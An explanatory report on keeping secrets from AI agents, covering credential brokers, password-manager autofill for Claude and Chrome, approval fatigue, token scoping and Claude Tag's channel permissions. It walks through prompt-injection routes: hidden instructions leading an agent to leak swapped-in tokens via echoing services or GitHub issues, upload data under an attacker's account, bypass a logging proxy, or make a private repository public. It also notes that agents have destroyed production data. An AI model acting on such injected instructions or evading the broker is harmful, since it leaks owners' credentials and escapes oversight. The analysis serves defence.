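The private key would stay secret, but the signature only logs the agent in. The agent then has an encrypted connection to the server and can run any command the account permits, and the broker cannot see what it does. Jin and colleagues object that this gives the agent a powerful ambient channel and that restrictions on forwarding are difficult to enforce.

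For SSH, CapSeal's broker logs in to the server and runs the command itself. The capability specifies the server, the user name, how the command must begin and how many arguments it may have. The paper's example allows at most three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output. The broker also compares the server's public key with a copy stored in the capability. This check provides origin binding because it would fail if an attacker redirected the server's name to another machine.

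Tools that expect agent forwarding need changes to work with this approach, and an agent cannot explore a server freely if someone has to approve the form of each command in advance. The limits also depend on choosing safe commands. For instance, `find`, which searches for files, can also delete them if given the right argument.

Infisical's web broker does not handle SSH, and Infisical recommends using HTTPS with a brokered token instead. Infisical has a separate product for servers and databases, in which the agent connects to a port on its own machine and a gateway adds the credential at the other end. Infisical says this product limits which accounts the agent may use and for how long (one hour by default), and records sessions. This suits an agent investigating a fault, when nobody can list the necessary commands beforehand, but it gives the agent more freedom than CapSeal does.

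### Services that send the secret back

Hiding a key from the agent in the outgoing request doesn't protect it if the service includes the key in its reply. In a demonstration by Infisical, Claude Code was told to send the dummy value `demo token` to Postman Echo, a service that returns whatever it receives. The reply contained the dummy value when no broker was used, but with the broker it contained the real credential stored in Agent Vault.

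Infisical presents this as proof that the swap works and says Claude only ever had the placeholder. However, the reply went back to Claude Code, so the agent received the real credential. This also contradicts Infisical's claim that real values are never returned to the agent at any point on the wire. Few services echo requests so openly, but some include parts of a request in error messages or debugging pages.

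The risk grows if the broker replaces placeholders in the body of a request as well as in its headers. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to get the agent to file a GitHub issue containing the placeholder. Because GitHub is an allowed host, the broker would swap in the real token, and GitHub would publish it. Anthropic warns that replacement in the body creates broader exposure, because agents often build the body from the content they are working on. It recommends limiting replacement to headers, but the default is to replace placeholders in both. The limit causes little trouble for most services, though it rules out those that expect the key in the body.

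A broker can also search replies for the secret and remove it, as CapSeal does. A simple search finds only exact copies, so the filter must check separately for other forms, such as a key written in Base64 text encoding or split across two fields. When a long reply arrives in pieces, the filter must also hold back part of it in case the secret spans two pieces, which delays the agent. Refusing to send the key to hosts that might return it is more reliable, but someone has to know how each host behaves.

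### Permitted calls that create a new key

Many services will issue a new credential to anyone who presents a valid one. For example, a program may send its stored secret to a login address and receive a session token for later requests. Anthropic warns that this token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. A filter that searches for the stored secret would not remove the token, because the two values are different. The agent then has a bearer token that works without the broker, and the log shows only an ordinary request to an approved host.

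Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. This keeps the token away from the agent, but someone has to repeat the exchange whenever the token expires. For MCP servers that use OAuth, the vault can renew the token automatically if the developer supplies the renewal details.

An administrator can also block the requests that create keys. This requires a list of those requests for every service, which must be updated when a service adds a new one. Blocking these requests also prevents legitimate work, such as having an agent set up access for a new program. A broker could instead remove the new key from the reply, store it and return a placeholder, but its developers would have to program it to recognize the format of each service's replies.

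### Data sent to an allowed host under another account

Origin binding protects the developer's key, but data can still leave through an approved host. A hidden instruction may contain an attacker's own API key for a service that the agent is allowed to use. If the agent uploads private files with that key, the files go to the attacker's account. A firewall that checks only the destination allows the upload because the host is approved.

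Haulos points out in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that the model provider can be such a destination, because the agent must reach the provider's API to work and an attacker can have an account there too. Airut, Haulos's system for running coding agents in a sandbox, therefore drops credentials that do not match the expected one. Infisical's broker removes the agent's own credentials from requests to services it manages, and CapSeal rejects sensitive authorisation headers that come from the agent. Agents that legitimately use several accounts with one service then need a separate rule for each account. The broker must also recognise every part of a request in which the service accepts a credential.

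The agent can also publish data under the developer's account, such as in a public issue. Rules about paths help if the address of each request names the repository. But GitHub and some other services also offer GraphQL, a query language that sends requests for different operations to the same address and puts the details in the body. A rule based only on the address cannot distinguish reading a list of changes from creating an issue in another repository. Blocking the address would disable GitHub's own command-line program, which relies on it heavily.

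Haulos extended Airut to inspect the body and check both the operation and the repository. This closes the gap for GitHub, but rules for individual services take work to write and maintain. Haulos also notes that a larger policy engine is more likely to contain bugs that an attacker can exploit.

### Wrong configuration

Several of these protections depend on settings that are easy to get wrong. The most dangerous mistake is to leave a secret without origin binding. Anthropic lets developers set a credential's network access to "unrestricted" for programs whose destinations can't be listed in advance. Anthropic notes in its reference documentation that the sandbox's own network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go. If that policy is also open, a hidden instruction can make the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the system will replace it with the real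 key. A list of allowed hosts prevents this, but requests to any host missing from the list will fail.

Infisical's broker has a different weak point. The agent can remove the variable that directs traffic through it. The key stays safe, because a request that bypasses the broker reaches GitHub without the token. But the request is not logged and avoids any limits on destinations. Infisical says the network in a full deployment must block all traffic that does not go through the broker. Programs that ignore proxy settings will then stop working.

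By default, even traffic that passes through the broker can reach any host. If a host has no rule, Infisical forwards the request unchanged, without adding a credential, so that agents can read documentation and install packages. An administrator can block these hosts instead, but then has to add a rule for every site the agent needs.

A broker does not protect a secret that the agent has permission to read directly. Infisical's launch command will not start an agent with such access unless the user sets an option to override the check. The command also does not take the broker's address from the project's settings file, because developers usually share that file with the code, and a malicious address would send every agent's traffic to the wrong machine.

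Agents should not be able to correct such settings themselves. In Infisical's system, an agent that needs a new service can only file a proposal. A person has to approve it and supply the credential, so an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning.

### The broker as a target

A broker moves keys from many agents into one place. Infisical's broker needs permission to read every secret that any of its agents uses. In July 2026, Infisical's *Security & Architecture* described a built-in role that let the broker read all the secret values in a project, and suggested a custom role for tighter limits. An attacker who takes over the broker can copy the keys of all its agents, while one who breaks into a single agent's machine can misuse that agent's access until an administrator stops it.

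The broker also holds a private key for making certificates. Because the agents trust these certificates, a thief who stole the key and could intercept the agents' traffic could impersonate any website to them. Infisical limits this danger by having the broker's certificate expire after seven days. The key for the root certificate, which the agents are set up to trust, stays on Infisical's server.

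The main countermeasure is to run the broker on a separate machine, on a private network, that runs no code written by the agents. An organisation can also give each team its own broker, with permission to read only that team's secrets. Both measures add machines and permissions to maintain. A broker is also a single point of failure, because agents lose access when it stops. Infisical supports running several copies at once, but each copy holds secrets in memory and adds another machine to defend.

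Infisical's broker checks permissions every 60 seconds by default, so an agent may keep its access for up to a minute after an administrator revokes it. A fast agent can make many requests in that time. Checking more often shortens the delay but increases the load on the server that stores the secrets.

For stronger protection, Jin and colleagues propose running the broker's sensitive parts in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that keeps its memory hidden even from the operating system. This would protect the keys from an attacker who controls the rest of the machine. The approach needs suitable hardware and separate work for each platform, and their prototype does not include it.

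## Website logins: password managers and biometric approval

Many websites have no API for the task a user wants done, so an agent has to log in through a browser as a person would. In agentic autofill, the agent asks for a login, a person approves the request, and the password manager fills in the form. 1Password and Google both offer versions of this and say that the model has no direct access to the password. Keeping a password from the model is harder than keeping an API key from it, because the password normally has to pass through a web page that the agent can read.

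### The password in the page

A broker can add a GitHub token to a request that has already left the agent's sandbox. With a login form, the password goes into the page first and the browser builds the request from it. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, break ordinary autofill into steps, which come down to these:

1. The user opens a page with a login form.
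2. The password manager finds the form and offers the passwords stored for that site.
3. The user picks one, and the password manager writes it into the form.
4. The user submits the form.
5. The browser puts the password into a request and sends it to the site.

After step 3, the password is part of the document object model (DOM), the browser's working copy of the page. Any script on the page can read it there, and so can a browser extension with access to the page. Many agents control the browser through such an extension, which sends the page's text or screenshots to the model. Dots hide the password in a screenshot, but the field still contains the characters, and many sites have a button that reveals them. One-time codes usually appear without dots.

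Advertising scripts already collect passwords this way. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of 100,000 popular websites, which found that at least 2–3% of the pages contained trackers that sent users' passwords elsewhere. They think the trackers were often just collecting whatever they could find. An agent that reads a whole page to find the login button could also pick up a password by accident, which would then be in its context and logs.

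### Putting a placeholder in the form

Researchers worked on this problem years before agents used browsers, because a script that an attacker injects into a login page can also read a password filled in there. Silver, Jana and colleagues (2014) tested attacks on autofill, and changes that existing password managers could adopt, in *Password Managers*. Stock and Johns (2014) proposed keeping the real password out of the page in *Protecting Users Against XSS-based Password Manager Abuse*. Their password manager fills the form with a random placeholder and, when the user submits the form, replaces the placeholder with the real password in the outgoing request. A credential broker replaces a placeholder with an API key in the same way.

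The swap needs origin binding and must apply only to the original password field. Otherwise, a malicious script could copy the placeholder into the site's search box and read the real password from a results page that repeats the search term. Stock and Johns also refuse to swap a placeholder in a web address, since scripts can read the address of the page they run on.

The method would have worked on most websites at the time. Among 4,000 popular sites, Stock and Johns found 2,143 with a login form. Only 30 of these handled the password in a way that broke the swap, mostly by transforming it in the page before sending it.

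An agent reading such a form would see only the placeholder. But today's browsers let extensions read the body of an outgoing request but not change it, so a password manager's extension can't swap in the real password there. Firefox used to allow such changes but removed the feature. Gautam and colleagues revived the idea by modifying Firefox and Bitwarden's extension, and their version was compatible with 97% of the 573 sites they tested. They also closed a gap in the original design that let other extensions read the password from the outgoing request after the swap. Thousands of Chrome extensions have enough permissions to do this, and an agent's own extension could be one of them.

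A password-manager company cannot make this change to Chrome or Safari on its own, but it can put the real password in the page and try to stop the agent from reading it.

### 1Password for Claude, from pairing to sign-in

1Password took that approach in 1Password for Claude, released in July 2026. The product runs only on Macs and requires the desktop apps and browser extensions for both 1Password and Claude. Suppose the developer now asks Claude to file the bug report through GitHub's website. The following account relies on 1Password's own security document.

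The developer first pairs the 1Password and Claude desktop apps. 1Password checks the Claude app's digital signature and confirms that the app is on a list of trusted partners and was published by Anthropic's developer team. It rejects requests from any other program. The developer then confirms the pairing with a fingerprint or the account password, according to 1Password's set-up instructions. The pairing applies to one 1Password account and stays in place for later tasks.

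Pairing alone does not give Claude access to any logins. Whenever a new agent session starts, the Claude app sends 1Password an identifier for it, and 1Password issues cryptographic keys tied to that identifier. Each later request must include proof of possession of those keys, so another browser extension cannot pose as Claude, and one session cannot use a login that the developer approved for a different one. However, 1Password relies on the Claude app to identify its own sessions correctly.

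When Claude reaches GitHub's login page, it sends 1Password a request that describes the task and may include a short reason. 1Password treats every part of this request as an untrusted claim, which is sensible because a hidden instruction on a web page could have influenced what the model wrote. 1Password uses the text only to search for matching logins and displays it without formatting, so the request can't imitate one of 1Password's own windows.

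The 1Password desktop app then shows an approval prompt with the matching logins already selected. The developer can choose a different login, add more or refuse. If the developer approves, the app releases the selected logins to that session only, and access lasts until the session ends.

The desktop app sends the approved items to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. A small relay program on the Mac passes the messages but cannot read them. The extension keeps the items encrypted in memory and never writes them to disk. It deletes them when Claude reports the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. 1Password says each new session requires a new prompt, which suggests Claude could use an approved login several times in one session without asking again.

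Before filling in a login, the extension checks that the page matches a website saved with it. If a hidden instruction had sent Claude to an imitation of GitHub, the extension would not have filled in the password, even though the developer had approved its use. This protection does not depend on the developer's attention or on the model, but the user can undo it. 1Password's instructions tell users who don't see the right login to edit its saved website address. A user who followed that advice on a fake site would make the login match it.

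Claude stops reading and tracking the page while 1Password fills in the form, submits it and checks that the submission went through. The password should be gone from the page when Claude looks again. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every value it filled in before reporting the failure. According to The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords*, 1Password also checks the page for exposed secrets after filling in the form.

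The pause is the most delicate part of the design because the real password is briefly in the page, and Claude's extension has its own access to that page. 1Password doesn't describe any way to enforce the pause, so the protection appears to depend on Anthropic's software working as agreed. If a bug made Claude's extension take a snapshot too early, the password could enter the model's context. The placeholder method would still be safe in that case because the page would contain a placeholder instead of the password.

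### Agentic Mode

An agent that can click anything on a page could also click a password manager's buttons. 1Password normally shows suggested logins beside a form, and the user clicks one to fill it in. If Claude could click these suggestions too, it could fill in a login without going through the approval prompt. Researchers have already reached a password vault through Perplexity's AI browser, Comet.

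1Password therefore built Agentic Mode, which removes the password manager's suggestions, notifications and save-password prompts from any tab an agent is controlling. It turns on automatically when Claude takes control of the browser, even if the user has never set up 1Password for Claude. The Next Web reports that it also works with other agents.

The user loses some convenience. The security document describes Agentic Mode as limited to the agent's tab, but according to 1Password's set-up instructions, the user cannot use the extension, including to log in to other websites, until they close Claude's group of tabs. A developer who wants to check a bank account while Claude files the bug report may have to interrupt the task or type the password.

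### What Claude receives and which risks remain

Claude can list the logins that the user has approved. For each one it receives:

- the item's title, such as "GitHub (work)"
- the username or email address
- the websites saved with the item

Claude can see the username but otherwise receives only messages that an operation succeeded or failed. A username is rarely secret, but a hidden instruction could make the agent pass it on, and it would help someone planning a phishing email. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* reports that 1Password's newer product for other agents hides usernames too, but Claude's users can't assume the same protection.

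1Password names four risks that it accepts:

- **An attacker on the Mac.** Someone who can run code under the user's account, or who has administrative control, can interfere with all of these protections.
- **A compromised Claude app.** After pairing, the app could send requests of its own. Each release would still need approval in a prompt that names Claude, but the user would be expecting prompts from Claude anyway.
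- **The website and its scripts.** Once 1Password submits the form, the site has the password. Any script on the page can read it too, including the trackers that Gautam and colleagues describe. Quick submission helps little here, because a script needs only a fraction of a second.
- **The agent's behaviour after login.** 1Password protects the password up to the moment of sign-in. What Claude does on GitHub afterwards depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

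People who log in by hand also face the attacker on the Mac and the malicious script. The other two risks exist only because an agent is involved. The fourth risk matters most, because an attacker who can steer the agent after login does not need the password.

There is little independent evidence of how well the product works. The Next Web noted at launch that it was not yet clear whether the approach would withstand prompt injection, which had already led AI browsers to leak credentials.

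### Browserbase and Google Chrome

1Password had built an earlier version for Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents. Wang (2025) announced it in October 2025 in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*. The agent works in a remote browser with 1Password's extension installed. When the agent needs a login, the user gets a prompt on a computer or phone, according to ITdaily's *1Password Reduces AI Login Risks with Agentic Autofill*. The user's device then sends the login to the remote extension over an end-to-end encrypted channel.

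The encryption prevents anyone who intercepts the password from reading it, but the remote extension must decrypt it to fill in the form, so the readable password is briefly on a machine the user does not control. With 1Password for Claude, the password stays on the user's Mac until the browser sends it to the website. Wang writes that a person must approve requests "by default" but does not explain whether a customer can change the default. Wang also does not mention pausing the agent's reading or clearing failed forms.

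The Next Web also reports 1Password's claim that its Claude product was the first browser integration to let an agent use credentials without direct access to them. That is hard to reconcile with the Browserbase version, which 1Password had announced in much the same terms nine months earlier.

Google is in a different position because it makes the browser, the password manager and the agent. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains that the agent must get the user's confirmation before Chrome signs in with a password from Google Password Manager. Google released the agent as Auto Browse in January 2026, to paying subscribers in the United States. Auto Browse also pauses before completing a purchase or posting on social media, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*.

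Parker states that the model has no direct access to stored passwords, but doesn't explain what keeps the model from reading a password that Chrome has entered in a form. Google could build the placeholder swap into Chrome, which 1Password cannot do.

| | 1Password for Claude | 1Password with Browserbase | Google Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | The user's Mac | A remote machine | The user's computer |
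| Who approves the login | The user, in a separate desktop app | The user, on a computer or phone, by default | The user, in Chrome |
| Protection while the password is in the page | Claude stops reading; 1Password clears the form if submission fails | Wang describes none | Parker describes none |
| Approval after login | Depends on Claude's own safeguards | Wang describes none | Before purchases, messages and some other actions |

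On 22 October 2026, 1Password announced a broader product called 1Password for Agents. Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot were to get it within days, while TechRadar's *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and Anthropic's Claude Duet as "coming soon". Engadget, however, reported that it already worked with all four. According to Mynavi News' *1Password、AIにパスワードを渡さずログイン AIエージェント向け連携機能を発表* (2026), agents differ in how often they require a user to approve a login. A user who connects several agents so cannot assume that each will ask for approval as often as Claude does.

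### What approval prevents

Asking a person to approve each login is slow, but attacks on password managers that did not ask are the best argument for doing it. Silver and colleagues found that some password managers filled in forms automatically, which let an attacker on the network extract several passwords without the user doing anything.

1Password used this argument in 2014 when it refused to fill in logins as soon as a page opened, a feature many customers wanted. The company already checked that the page matched the saved site, but it worried that an attacker who got around that check could use a malicious page to collect many passwords silently. Requiring a separate human action for each password keeps one flaw from exposing the whole vault at once.

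The same holds for an agent under an attacker's control. It can request the developer's bank login, but the prompt then shows the bank's name when the developer is expecting GitHub, which even a fairly inattentive person might notice. If the developer is asleep, no one approves the request and the login isn't released. 1Password also records every release in the account's history, which helps the developer see later which passwords to change.

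An approval prompt is harder to abuse when it appears outside the web page. heise online's *Password manager* describes an attack in which a malicious website makes a password manager's menu invisible and places it over a cookie banner. Victims think they are dismissing the banner, but their click makes the password manager fill in a form that the attacker can read. The researcher, Toth, examined several password managers, including 1Password and Bitwarden. A web page cannot hide or move a separate desktop app's window, and tricking someone into giving a fingerprint is harder than tricking them into clicking. An agent that controls only the browser cannot supply the fingerprint either.

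### How carefully people read the prompts

These benefits depend on the person reading the prompt. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after many similar, mostly harmless requests. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, which by default used to ask users before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. A better sign is that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point either switched the checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

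Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

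Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which an automated classifier checks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic conceded in an earlier article that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The study is still good evidence that many people don't review that carefully, even when the danger is plainly visible.

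It is less clear how well these results carry over to logins. A login prompt is rarer than a prompt to approve a command, names a familiar website and usually requires a finger on a sensor. Users can be critical when a question seems to matter, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though some of those plans were presumably just not what the user wanted. But touching a sensor soon becomes a habit too, and 1Password's prompt appears with a login already selected. 1Password's security document contains no figures on how often users refuse.

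Even a careful person can be worn down by repetition. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone wrongly approves 5% of bad requests and an attacker gets 20 of them in front of that person. If the decisions are independent, the person refuses all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one request succeeds is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

To keep that chance below 10%, the person could approve only about one bad request in 200. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate an attacker would usually succeed on the first attempt.

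One person's decisions are not independent of each other. Someone who notices one strange request may stop the agent, which would make the later attempts fail, while someone who is tired or doesn't understand the prompt may approve them all. The calculation fits better if an attacker targets 20 different people once each, for example with a hidden instruction on a popular web page.

Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but each approval would have to cover more. 1Password compromises by asking the user to approve a whole session at once. The developer sees one prompt for GitHub instead of several, but Claude may use that login for up to nine hours.

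### Approving a login and approving what follows

When someone approves a 1Password request with a fingerprint, the Mac's sensor confirms only that the finger matches one enrolled on that computer, which may also have family members' fingerprints. The match shows that an enrolled person was present and released a particular login to a particular session. It does not show that the person read the prompt, that the agent's stated reason was true, or what the agent will do with the account.

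Suppose a developer asks Claude to file a bug report on GitHub, where a stranger has left a comment under an old report with a hidden instruction to make one of the developer's private repositories public. Claude requests the GitHub login. The approval prompt is accurate and the website is genuine, so the developer is right to approve. Claude then looks through the old reports for duplicates, reads the comment and may follow the instruction. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped, because the instruction was in a comment Claude had not yet read.

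Requiring the user to approve a login can therefore stop an attack that needs an unexpected account, such as the developer's bank, but not one that uses the account the task already requires. Engadget warns that even without an attacker, a signed-in agent may order the wrong product or book a holiday that the user cannot cancel.

1Password generally treats filling in a form as the security boundary of its autofill. This is a natural boundary when a person logs in by hand, since the same person decides what to click next. With an agent, the user may make their last decision before the agent takes any of the actions that matter. Chrome partly addresses this gap by asking the user to confirm again before the agent makes a purchase or sends a message.

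A website login also gives the agent more power than a narrowly limited API token would. For example, logging in to GitHub with the developer's password gives access to the whole account, including its settings and every private repository.

Some websites limit the damage by asking for the password again before a sensitive change, as GitHub does before a user adds an SSH key. The check is meant to confirm that the account's owner is still at the keyboard. If Claude can reuse an approved login until the session ends, it could pass this check without another fingerprint from the developer.

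## Limiting what an agent can do with a credential it cannot see

A broker changes who can read a GitHub token but not which requests GitHub accepts with it. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their company's vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments by people who work for the vendor, not measurements, but they had no commercial reason to understate the vault's effect on excess permissions.

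Reducing that second risk means limiting the token itself, or having a person confirm the most damaging actions.

### Narrow scopes

A scope is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. GitHub lets a developer create a token for selected repositories, with separate permissions for issues, code and settings. If the agent's token can only write issues in one repository, GitHub will refuse a request to delete that repository or copy a different private repository, whatever the model has read. GitHub makes this check itself, so it works even if the agent's software or the broker has a bug. The check doesn't prevent harm within the scope, such as the agent posting private text in an issue.

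Tasks can fail when a token's permissions are too narrow. Suppose the developer sees the bug report and asks the agent to fix the bug as well. The token doesn't allow code changes, so the agent has to stop until someone issues a broader one. People who expect this tend to grant too much access at the start. The November 2025 version of the MCP specification partly addresses the problem by letting a server refuse a call and name the missing scope, which the agent's program can then ask the user to grant. This lets the developer start with a narrow token, though a hidden instruction could also lead the agent to ask for more access.

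Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. An agent could then use a credential that can't change anything to search old bug reports, which contain comments from strangers. This requires setting up and maintaining two credentials instead of one, and the protection is lost if the agent can switch to the writing credential at any time.

### Short-lived tokens and revocation

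A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But expiry doesn't stop a thief who uses the token immediately, or a hijacked agent whose software keeps renewing its access.

An overnight job will outlast its first token and stop halfway if it can't get another. Its software therefore needs a way to renew the token, usually a longer-lived refresh token or a private key. That secret then needs the protection, preferably in a broker.

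Revocation cancels a token before it expires, but someone first has to notice the problem. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. An administrator may also hesitate to revoke a token that several agents share, because doing so stops all of them. Giving each agent its own token avoids this problem.

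1Password argues for confirming authority every time a person or program uses a secret, instead of once at login. ITPro's *AI agents are creating new identity security risks* reports that the company planned to issue narrowly scoped credentials to agents as they run. This reduces the number of permanent keys. However, the issuing system must be available whenever an agent needs a credential, and its power to create credentials makes it a valuable target.

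### Measuring exposure in repository-hours

An invented example shows how much narrow scopes and short lifetimes can achieve. Suppose an agent has a token for 40 repositories that is valid for 90 days. Multiplying repositories by hours gives its exposure:

40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours.

A token that is valid for one repository and one hour exposes one repository-hour. The table also lists the two intermediate combinations, on the assumption that every token permits deletion.

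| Token | Repository-hours | Repositories an agent could delete in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 repositories, 90 days | 86,400 | 40 |
| 40 repositories, 1 hour | 40 | 40 |
| 1 repository, 90 days | 2,160 | 1 |
| 1 repository, 1 hour | 1 | 1 |

By this measure, a short-lived token for all 40 repositories is much safer than a long-lived token for one. That ranking is right if the danger is a thief who finds an old token in a log, but wrong if a hidden instruction hijacks the agent while it works, because the agent could delete all 40 repositories well within an hour.

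The measure also counts every hour and every repository equally, whether the token can only read public documentation or can change the code of a payment system. A deletion takes seconds, and agents have already destroyed production data this way. Recovery depends on backups. If someone copies code, the owner cannot take the copy back, no matter when the token expires.

Renewal also hides some of the exposure. If the agent's software fetches a new one-hour token for a repository every hour for 90 days, a thief who steals one token gets one repository-hour of access, but someone who controls the agent throughout gets 2,160.

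### Token exchange

An agent often needs to act for a particular person at a particular service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set out a method for this in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), also known as RFC 8693. A program hands in one token and receives another that suits the job. If a company runs its own issue tracker, filing the bug report could go like this:

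1. The developer signs in, and the agent's program receives a token that identifies the developer.
2. The program sends this token to the company's authorisation server, together with a token that identifies the agent. It also names the issue tracker and the scope it wants.
3. The server checks whether the developer may file issues and whether this agent may act for the developer.
4. The server returns a new token for the issue tracker, ideally with a narrow scope and a short lifetime.
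5. The agent's program, or a broker, uses the new token to file the issue.

The standard allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the developer, so the issue tracker cannot tell the agent from the developer. With delegation, the token also names the agent in a field called `act`, for "actor", so the tracker can record that the agent filed the issue on the developer's behalf.

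If one agent passes work to another, nested `act` fields can show the whole chain. Under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the person and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. So if an untrusted agent was involved earlier, a service can't refuse the request on the basis of this field alone.

This needs an authorisation server with rules about which agents may act for whom, and services that accept its tokens. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. If the server grants whatever the program requests, the exchange adds work without reducing the agent's authority.

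### Tokens tied to a key

The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (2023) describes how to stop a thief from using a copied token. The client (the program that uses the token) creates a private key and a matching public key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. The client then signs a short statement for each request, containing the request's method and address, the time and a unique identifier. The service rejects the token if the signature is missing or was made with another key. 1Password uses a similar idea to tie an approved login to one Claude session.

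If a token is bound to a private key, someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key. But a thief can take both if the key is in a file beside the token, so the key should be kept in a broker or in hardware that prevents its export. Binding also does not protect against a hijacked agent, because the legitimate client signs the attacker's request like any other. The main drawback is that both the client and the service have to support the method.

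### Approval of single actions

A prompt to approve a single action comes later than a login prompt and can show what the action would do. If a stranger's comment told the agent to make a private repository public, the developer would see that request and could refuse it.

Kenney and colleagues would require a person to approve transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive calls. For this to work, a program outside the model has to hold the request, show the person its actual contents, such as the recipient and amount of a payment, and send exactly what the person approved. The program can't rely on a summary written by the agent, because an attacker may have influenced it.

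Identifying which actions need approval can be hard. MCP lets the author of a tool mark it as read-only or destructive, but under its specification, clients should not trust these marks unless they trust the server. A tool that can run any command may be harmless in one call and delete a database in the next. An agent can also export a customer list one record at a time, and no single request would look like a bulk export.

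An agent that needs approval to delete an old file at two in the morning has to wait or skip the step. Frequent prompts also lead to careless approvals, as Anthropic found among Claude Code users, so the list of actions that require approval has to be short. A service can reduce the need for prompts before deletions by keeping deleted data for a week, but a similar delay doesn't help once the agent has published text.

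### Acting as the user or with a separate account

An agent that acts as its user has that user's rights. An employee could not use it to look up everyone's salary, because the personnel database would apply the employee's own limits. But the agent may be able to do everything its user can, even when the task requires far less, and the logs may not show which of them acted.

An agent with its own account can have fewer rights than any of its users. Its actions appear under its own name, and an administrator can disable the account without locking anyone out. Scheduled jobs keep running when the employee who set them up leaves. But if several people can give the agent orders, they can all use its rights, including rights they don't have themselves.

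### Claude Tag in Slack

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Tag, an agent for the workplace chat service Slack. Anyone in a channel can give it a task by typing @Claude. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the product moves permissions from the individual user to the channel.

An administrator, whom Anthropic calls an Owner, sets up Claude's accounts. At first, Claude can read and post in the Slack channels it belongs to and search public ones, but it can't access outside systems. The Owner then adds connections, groups them into an access bundle and attaches the bundle to a workspace or channel. The Owner can limit a credential to one host, one path prefix or read-only methods. A broker supplies the credential and blocks requests to any host the Owner has not allowed.

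If a developer in the payments channel asks Claude to fix a bug, the proposed change appears on GitHub under the Claude app's name. A colleague who makes the same request there gets the same access. In a direct message, Claude instead uses the sender's own account and connections.

By default, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can give Claude instructions in a channel, even without a Claude account. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) points out that nothing ties a request to the requester's own permissions in the connected service. An intern with no access to a private repository could join a channel whose bundle includes it and ask Claude what the code contains. Slack's own GitHub integration would block this because it uses each person's GitHub token.

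This is the confused deputy problem in its narrower sense, where the agent is allowed to open a resource but the person asking is not. In its instructions for attaching bundles, which Tenable quotes, Anthropic warns that in a public channel "the channel's join policy becomes the effective access control". A Slack administrator who lets people join the channel freely is therefore also letting them use the company's GitHub access, perhaps without knowing it.

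The arrangement also limits the damage from a hidden instruction in the thread. Claude doesn't gain the wider permissions of a senior engineer who tags it, so the instruction can only lead it to misuse the access the Owner chose for that channel.

The separation is less complete for some services. According to Tenable, OAuth connections other than GitHub, such as Google Drive, use the login of the administrator who set them up. If the administrator connects a personal account, everyone in the channel may be able to reach that person's files through Claude. Anthropic describes a separate service account in each connected tool, so the Owner should create one before connecting the service.

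Owners can restrict Claude to members of the organisation or to certain roles. People without the right role then cannot start a session, and Claude treats their messages in existing threads as untrusted. If those messages still reach the model, part of this protection depends on the model ignoring instructions in them.

Tenable, a security company and Anthropic partner, reported its concerns on 30 June. Anthropic replied within three hours to explain the design, and later passed Tenable's comments about setup to its product team. Tenable advises reviewing channel membership and bundles together, keeping each bundle small, and using individual logins where the task allows. Following this advice means making a decision about access for every new channel, and Claude will fail at tasks that need a connection the channel lacks.

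Anthropic plans to let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access, and to add checks on the individual user. It has already changed whether Claude can use personal connections in channels. According to one page of Anthropic's documentation, Claude cannot, but according to the page on agent identity, it can once the user gives permission. The reference page *Claude Tag* dates the change to September 2026. A developer can now let Claude use rights that the channel doesn't have, but everyone in the thread can read any result Claude posts there.

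### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity and Meta

Website owners may also want a say in whether an agent can use a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop in a signed-in account. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that it would not allow this. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself in the label that browsers send to websites, but Perplexity declined to have it do so.

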